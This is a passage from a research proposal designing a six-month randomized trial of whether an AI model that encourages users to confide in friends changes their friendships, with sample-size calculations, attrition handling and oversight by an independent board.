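Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that the versions behave differently. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated method that turns written principles into test cases and uses language models to grade the replies. Among the 16 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's principles, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. Those models are now old, but the results show why nobody should assume that a model follows its instructions. The company would probably update its assistant during the six months, but the comparison would remain fair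 if all three groups received each update on the same day.

The study would last six months so that friends have time to need something in return. Every month, the researchers would ask participants two main questions about the previous week: how many times they took a problem to someone they know, and how many times they helped someone who brought one to them. The researchers would also measure loneliness and satisfaction with friends.

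People using the encouraging version might exaggerate how often they call friends, because the assistant has been telling them to call. To check this, each participant could name two friends who agree to report how often the participant has confided in them or helped them. These friends wouldn't know which version the participant was using.

The trial should be able to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on loneliness when people gave up ChatGPT. If people take two problems a week to someone they know, with a standard deviation of two, that would be one more problem every five weeks. The researchers would make two comparisons on each main question, even-handed with standard and encouraging with even-handed. Because four tests give chance more opportunities to produce a false result, each test has to meet a stricter standard, which raises the number of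 people needed:

| Step in the calculation | People per group |
|---|---|
| One test | 1,570 |
| Four tests, each at the 1.25% level | 2,230 |
| Adjusting for answers at the start, if they correlate at 0.5 with later ones | 1,670 |
| Recruiting extra people in case 40% drop out | 2,790 |

The three groups would need about 8,400 people in all. That is a large trial, but smaller than the French one, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit them easily. Limiting the trial to people who discuss relationships with the assistant keeps the required number down. If only one participant in five did so, an effect of 0.10 among them would shrink to 0.02 overall, and the trial would need 25 times as many people.

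The encouraging version could also drive away the people it is meant to help. Suppose 90% of its users stay and take 0.2 more problems a week to other people, while 10% feel rejected, switch to a more flattering app and take one fewer problem a week to other people. The average gain is only 0.08, but researchers who looked only at the people who stayed would report 0.2. They should therefore keep surveying everyone, including people who stop using the assistant, and count them in their original groups.

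Each month, participants would also report which other AI products they had used and whether the assistant had ever made them feel unwelcome. Phone records from those willing to share them would help show whether people had moved to a companion app. With 2,790 people in each group, the study could use the company's usage records to detect a rise from 10% to about 12.4% in the share who leave.

People with nobody to confide in are the most likely to feel rejected, and an average could easily hide the effect on them. If they made up 17% of the sample, as in the Verasight survey, only about 280 of them in each trial group would finish. That is enough to detect an effect of around 0.2 but not 0.1, so the researchers should recruit more of them. An independent board should review the results every month and stop the suggestions to these people if the results show harm. It should also investigate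 any case where the assistant urged someone to contact a person who had threatened them.

Linthicum and colleagues recommend closer partnerships between companies and academics, because companies have the data and academics are more independent. Independence would be especially important here because a company might be reluctant to publish a finding that the version of its assistant that is best for users' friendships loses customers. The academics should therefore have the right to publish whatever they find.

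The researchers should also decide in advance what each result would mean. If the even-handed version led people to confide in and help their friends more often, without driving more of them to other products, the company would have good reason to make it the default. The encouraging version is more intrusive, so it should have to do better than that to be justified. If it led people to call their friends more often but help them no more than before, the friends would hear more about other people's troubles and get nothing extra in return.
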